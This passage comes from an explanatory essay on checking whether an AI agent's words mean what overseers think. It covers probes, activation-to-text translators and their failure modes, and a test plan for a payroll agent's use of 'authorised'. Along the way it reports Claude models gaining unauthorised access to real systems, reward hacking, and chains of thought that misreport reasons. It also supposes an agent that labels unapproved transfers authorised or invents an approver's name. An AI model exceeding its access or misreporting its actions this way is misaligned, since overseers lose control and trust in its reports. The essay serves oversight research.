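The last of the four effects shows why the check is necessary. Before training, the new word's vector was a copy of the vector for "single". After training, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for the word, but none of them made it use "like" much more often. Gemma had apparently described the word's starting point rather than what training had added. An overseer who had only asked the model what the word meant would have received a coherent answer that didn't explain the word's effect.

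The longer descriptions did better, but Gemini wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. For the word that increased the use of "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its description on how often "like" occurred in those answers, regardless of what Gemma wrote about the word.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

Text can also affect a model without containing anything for an overseer to interpret. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others described an effect called subliminal learning. A language model that prefers a particular animal writes slightly different number sequences than it otherwise would, and a second model trained on those sequences picks up the preference. The effect occurs between models of the same family, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to those models rather than a code that a reader could break.

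The numbers keep their ordinary values, so it would be misleading to say that they mean the animal. The second model changes because training on them adjusts its weights, not because it understands a message. "Lack", by contrast, affects a model that only reads it. Because subliminal learning requires training, an overseer who checks a chain of thought before approving a payment faces little risk from it. The risk arises if a developer later trains a related model on the text. Reading every line first would not reveal a trait that the lines pass on, so the developer has to compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

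Hewitt and colleagues suggest studying such text by training a new word on it, as they did with one-sentence answers, and then asking the model to describe the word. An overseer would still have to check the description with plug-in evaluation.

### Reading beliefs and goals from mechanisms

These experiments use only prompts and outputs, but a developer can also inspect the model's internal calculations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using these calculations to work out what a system believes and what it is trying to achieve. The aim is a "thought log" that lists these beliefs and goals as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will win with probability 0.8, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

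Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even an overseer who knew the whole proposition would not know whether the system wants it, expects it or is only supposing it. Chalmers doesn't require the system to have a mind. He uses these terms loosely enough that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

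Theories of what an internal state represents mostly rely on two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. On this principle, certain brain cells represent edges because they fire when edges are in view. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. A word's role in a model likewise includes both what causes the model to write it and what effects it then has.

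An overseer can test the first side with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and others trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. The probes succeeded, but the network might not have been using the information they found. So the researchers changed the activations for one square from black to white. The network then chose moves that suited a white piece there, which is much better evidence than the probes' success alone that it was using those activations to keep track of the board.

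Outside a board game, the main difficulty is knowing the right answers. To train a probe for "someone approved this transfer", a developer needs many transfers already known to be approved or not. Each new proposition needs its own probe, and it isn't obvious how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. Even so, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. That signal needn't be the model's concept of hacking, though. Chalmers makes the same point about an internal feature that is active when a model flatters its user, since someone can flatter without thinking about flattery.

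Another of Chalmers's examples shows how fragile such attributions can be. Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If we attribute to the model the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, we correctly predict its travel advice but not how it continues that prompt.

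Chains of thought seem to avoid these problems because they are already in sentences. Chalmers calls them "pre-interpreted" and thinks that at best they could serve as a kind of thought log. The two main weaknesses he sees are that they often misreport why a model gave its answer and that they probably leave out a lot. A third weakness is that they are pre-interpreted only if the words have their usual meanings.

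### Translating activations into text

Probes answer questions that someone thought to ask. A newer kind of tool writes out in English what a model's activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for Anthropic's Claude models. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

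error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructed vector. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 if it recovers every vector exactly. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is essentially the translation game in which "punk" came to mean "child", because the reward depends only on what the second network recovers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the error doesn't require the text to be related in meaning to the vector. As safeguards, they first train both parts on summaries Claude wrote of the text the model was processing, then penalize the verbalizer during the game for moving far from that style. Neither safeguard compares the verbalizer's text with what the model is computing.

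The tool has produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. One of these messages mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

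In another test, the model had to finish a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and according to the translation, it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the translation, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations, the rhyme changed about half the time, often to "mouse". So the translation was connected, though imperfectly, to what the model did next.

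The translations also contain many false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The translations get the general theme right more often than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows that the reconstruction score can reveal little about whether a tool's claims are true. The experimenters trained one tool normally. For another, they asked Claude to make every statement in the initial summaries false. Claude then judged whether each tool's claims were true of the text the small model was processing.

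| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score before reward training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score after reward training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reward training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reward training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the two tools recovered the activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second tool's claims were false. Even in the normal tool, reward training raised the score while making true claims rarer. One likely reason false claims didn't hurt reconstruction more is that both tools usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which helps a lot. Another is that the claims may have been false in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn to decode, just as agent B learned to decode "punk".

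Reward training removed some nonsense. When the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the tool's output within 100 training steps. A sentence that never varies takes up space and carries no information about the vector. Training therefore tends to remove text that doesn't help reconstruct the vector, but it can keep false statements that do help.

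The figures come from one small model and a small set of training texts. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, making true claims about the theme 64% of the time and about details 24% of the time. Yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so a developer who chose between the tools by that score would have chosen the less accurate one.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models are becoming better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch fewer issues. Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

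### Who interprets the translator?

If an overseer doubts that "authorised" has its usual meaning in a model's text, a tool that translates the model's activations as "this transfer is authorised" has the same problem as Davidson's Saturnian translator, because its own words need interpreting too. A second tool that explained the first would also need interpreting, and so on without end. The reconstructor can decode the verbalizer's words, but that doesn't help the overseer interpret them, just as it didn't help that one small model could follow another's reasoning.

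Several of the experiments above avoid the regress by ending in a result that needs no interpretation. Hewitt and colleagues counted sentences to find out whether "lack" shortens answers. Jones and colleagues could not measure dishonesty by counting, so they used GPT-4 as a judge and then had to check whether it applied words like "dishonest" as people do. They compared its judgements with those of three people on 200 examples. When all three people agreed, GPT-4 agreed with them 97% of the time.

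In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) uses a tool that writes example texts that should produce a pattern of activations, rather than a description of the pattern. Anyone can run the original model on those texts and measure whether they produce the pattern, without having to interpret the tool's words. The tool found texts that activated 89% of a set of internal features it had not been trained on. The overseer still has to work out what the texts have in common, and more than one answer may fit. But each answer implies that certain new texts will produce the pattern and others won't, and the overseer can test this by running the model on those texts too.

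An overseer can test a description in the same way. Suppose a tool's output reads, "Nobody has signed for this, but the system will accept it." An overseer who reads this as ordinary English can predict that the agent will stop if the system begins to refuse the transfer, and that a new signature will make no difference. The payment records show whether the agent stopped. If the predictions keep coming true in new cases, the overseer can rely on the ordinary reading of the tool's output for this purpose, without another translator.

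The predictions have to be better than the overseer could make without the tool. Say that an overseer who sees only the agent's instructions predicts its next action correctly 70% of the time, and that with the translations the overseer gets 38 of 40 new cases right. If the translations added nothing, the chance of doing at least that well would be

780 × 0.7³⁸ × 0.3² + 40 × 0.7³⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0001

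or about one in 10,000. Had the overseer been right 95% of the time without the tool, the same 38 correct predictions would show nothing about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of reasoning where they could not check a translation directly. Their tool's translations sometimes indicated that a model suspected it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a suspicion, but if the translations are right, it should appear in them more often during tests than in real use, and less often when a test is made more realistic. Both predictions were correct.

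Testing a tool's predictions doesn't stop every version of the regress. A permuted reading of the tool's words would make all the same predictions, but that alternative makes no practical difference. The more serious problem is that the new cases used to test the tool may differ from those in which the overseer will later rely on it. As with the 3,000 clean checks, no number of successes rules this out. Success also supports only the particular claims tested. A tool that names the right rhyme may still be wrong about why the model chose it, so an overseer who needs the reason has to test a prediction that depends on the reason.

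### Testing "authorised"

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models could reach the internet because another organisation had set up a test environment incorrectly. Anthropic blames weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these causes requires a model to misunderstand the word "authorised", but the incidents show that a real system can let an agent do things that no one has permitted it to do.

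The payroll agent may have learned to call a transfer authorised when the payment software accepts it, whether or not anyone approved it. In normal work the two go together, so the overseer has to create cases in which they don't. The agent must be able to see both the approval records and the software's response each time. Otherwise, a wrong answer might only show that it lacked information. Suppose the agent writes "This transfer is authorised" at these rates:

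| | Software accepts it | Software blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone approved it | 98% | 30% |
| Nobody approved it | 85% | 3% |

An audit of normal work would contain only the first and last of these figures, 98% and 3%, and would make the agent look almost perfect. The other two show what the word follows. Averaged over both rows, a change in the software's response changes the rate by

[(98 − 30) + (85 − 3)] / 2 = 75 percentage points

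while a change in approval, averaged over both columns, changes it by

[(98 − 85) + (30 − 3)] / 2 = 20 percentage points

Approval has some influence, but the software's response has far more.

The overseer next tests how the agent interprets the word. The overseer tells it to "send every authorised transfer" and records what it sends. Then, as in plug-in evaluation, the overseer replaces "every authorised transfer" with "every transfer with a form signed by the finance director", and then with "every transfer that the software accepts". In the mismatched cases these two instructions require opposite actions, so the agent's response to the original instruction will match one or the other. The replacements should mention forms, names and software responses, because the meaning of a word like "approved" could have shifted along with that of "authorised".

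An agent might read the word in its ordinary sense but write it to mean only that the software permits something. Its reports would then be misleading even though it could follow instructions correctly. Asking the agent who approved a transfer can help explain why. If it replies that nobody did but the software accepted the transfer, it is probably using the word in the second sense. If it invents a name, it may be trying to make an unapproved transfer look approved.

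The word "authorised" could also have a side effect like that of "enthusiastic". For example, an agent might stop checking the account number when the overseer tells it that a transfer is authorised. This doesn't necessarily show that the word's meaning has changed, since people also check less carefully once someone else has approved something. To test whether the word itself is responsible, the overseer can instead tell the agent who signed the form and when, and see whether it still skips the check.

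Other words may have the same effect on the agent as "authorised". The overseer can ask the agent for synonyms and search its logs for words that often come just before it releases a payment. If "routine" is one of them, the overseer can insert "This transfer is routine" into the agent's reasoning and see whether it releases unapproved payments more often. If it does, a monitor that searches only for "authorised" will miss some of those payments.

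A developer with access to the activations can also train two probes, one for whether someone approved the transfer and one for whether the software accepts it. Telling the two apart requires the mismatched cases. The developer then changes each signal in turn, as in the Othello experiment. If removing the approval signal leaves "authorised" in place but removing the acceptance signal makes it disappear, the word depends on whether the software accepts the transfer. If the approval probe shows that the agent has registered the missing signature, ignorance can't explain the report. A translation of the activations may suggest other explanations, such as that the agent expects nobody to check, and each needs its own test.

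Finally, the overseer writes down predictions for cases unlike the earlier ones, such as an approval that expired yesterday, covers only half the amount, or came from a deputy while the director was on holiday. A few experienced accountants should judge the same transfers. Like the human listeners in the picture game, they are useful because they know the word from ordinary practice and not from the agent's training. They won't always agree about cases like the deputy's approval. Where they disagree, the ordinary meaning of "authorised" doesn't settle the question, and the company has to decide whether the transfer is authorised before it can fault the agent's answer.
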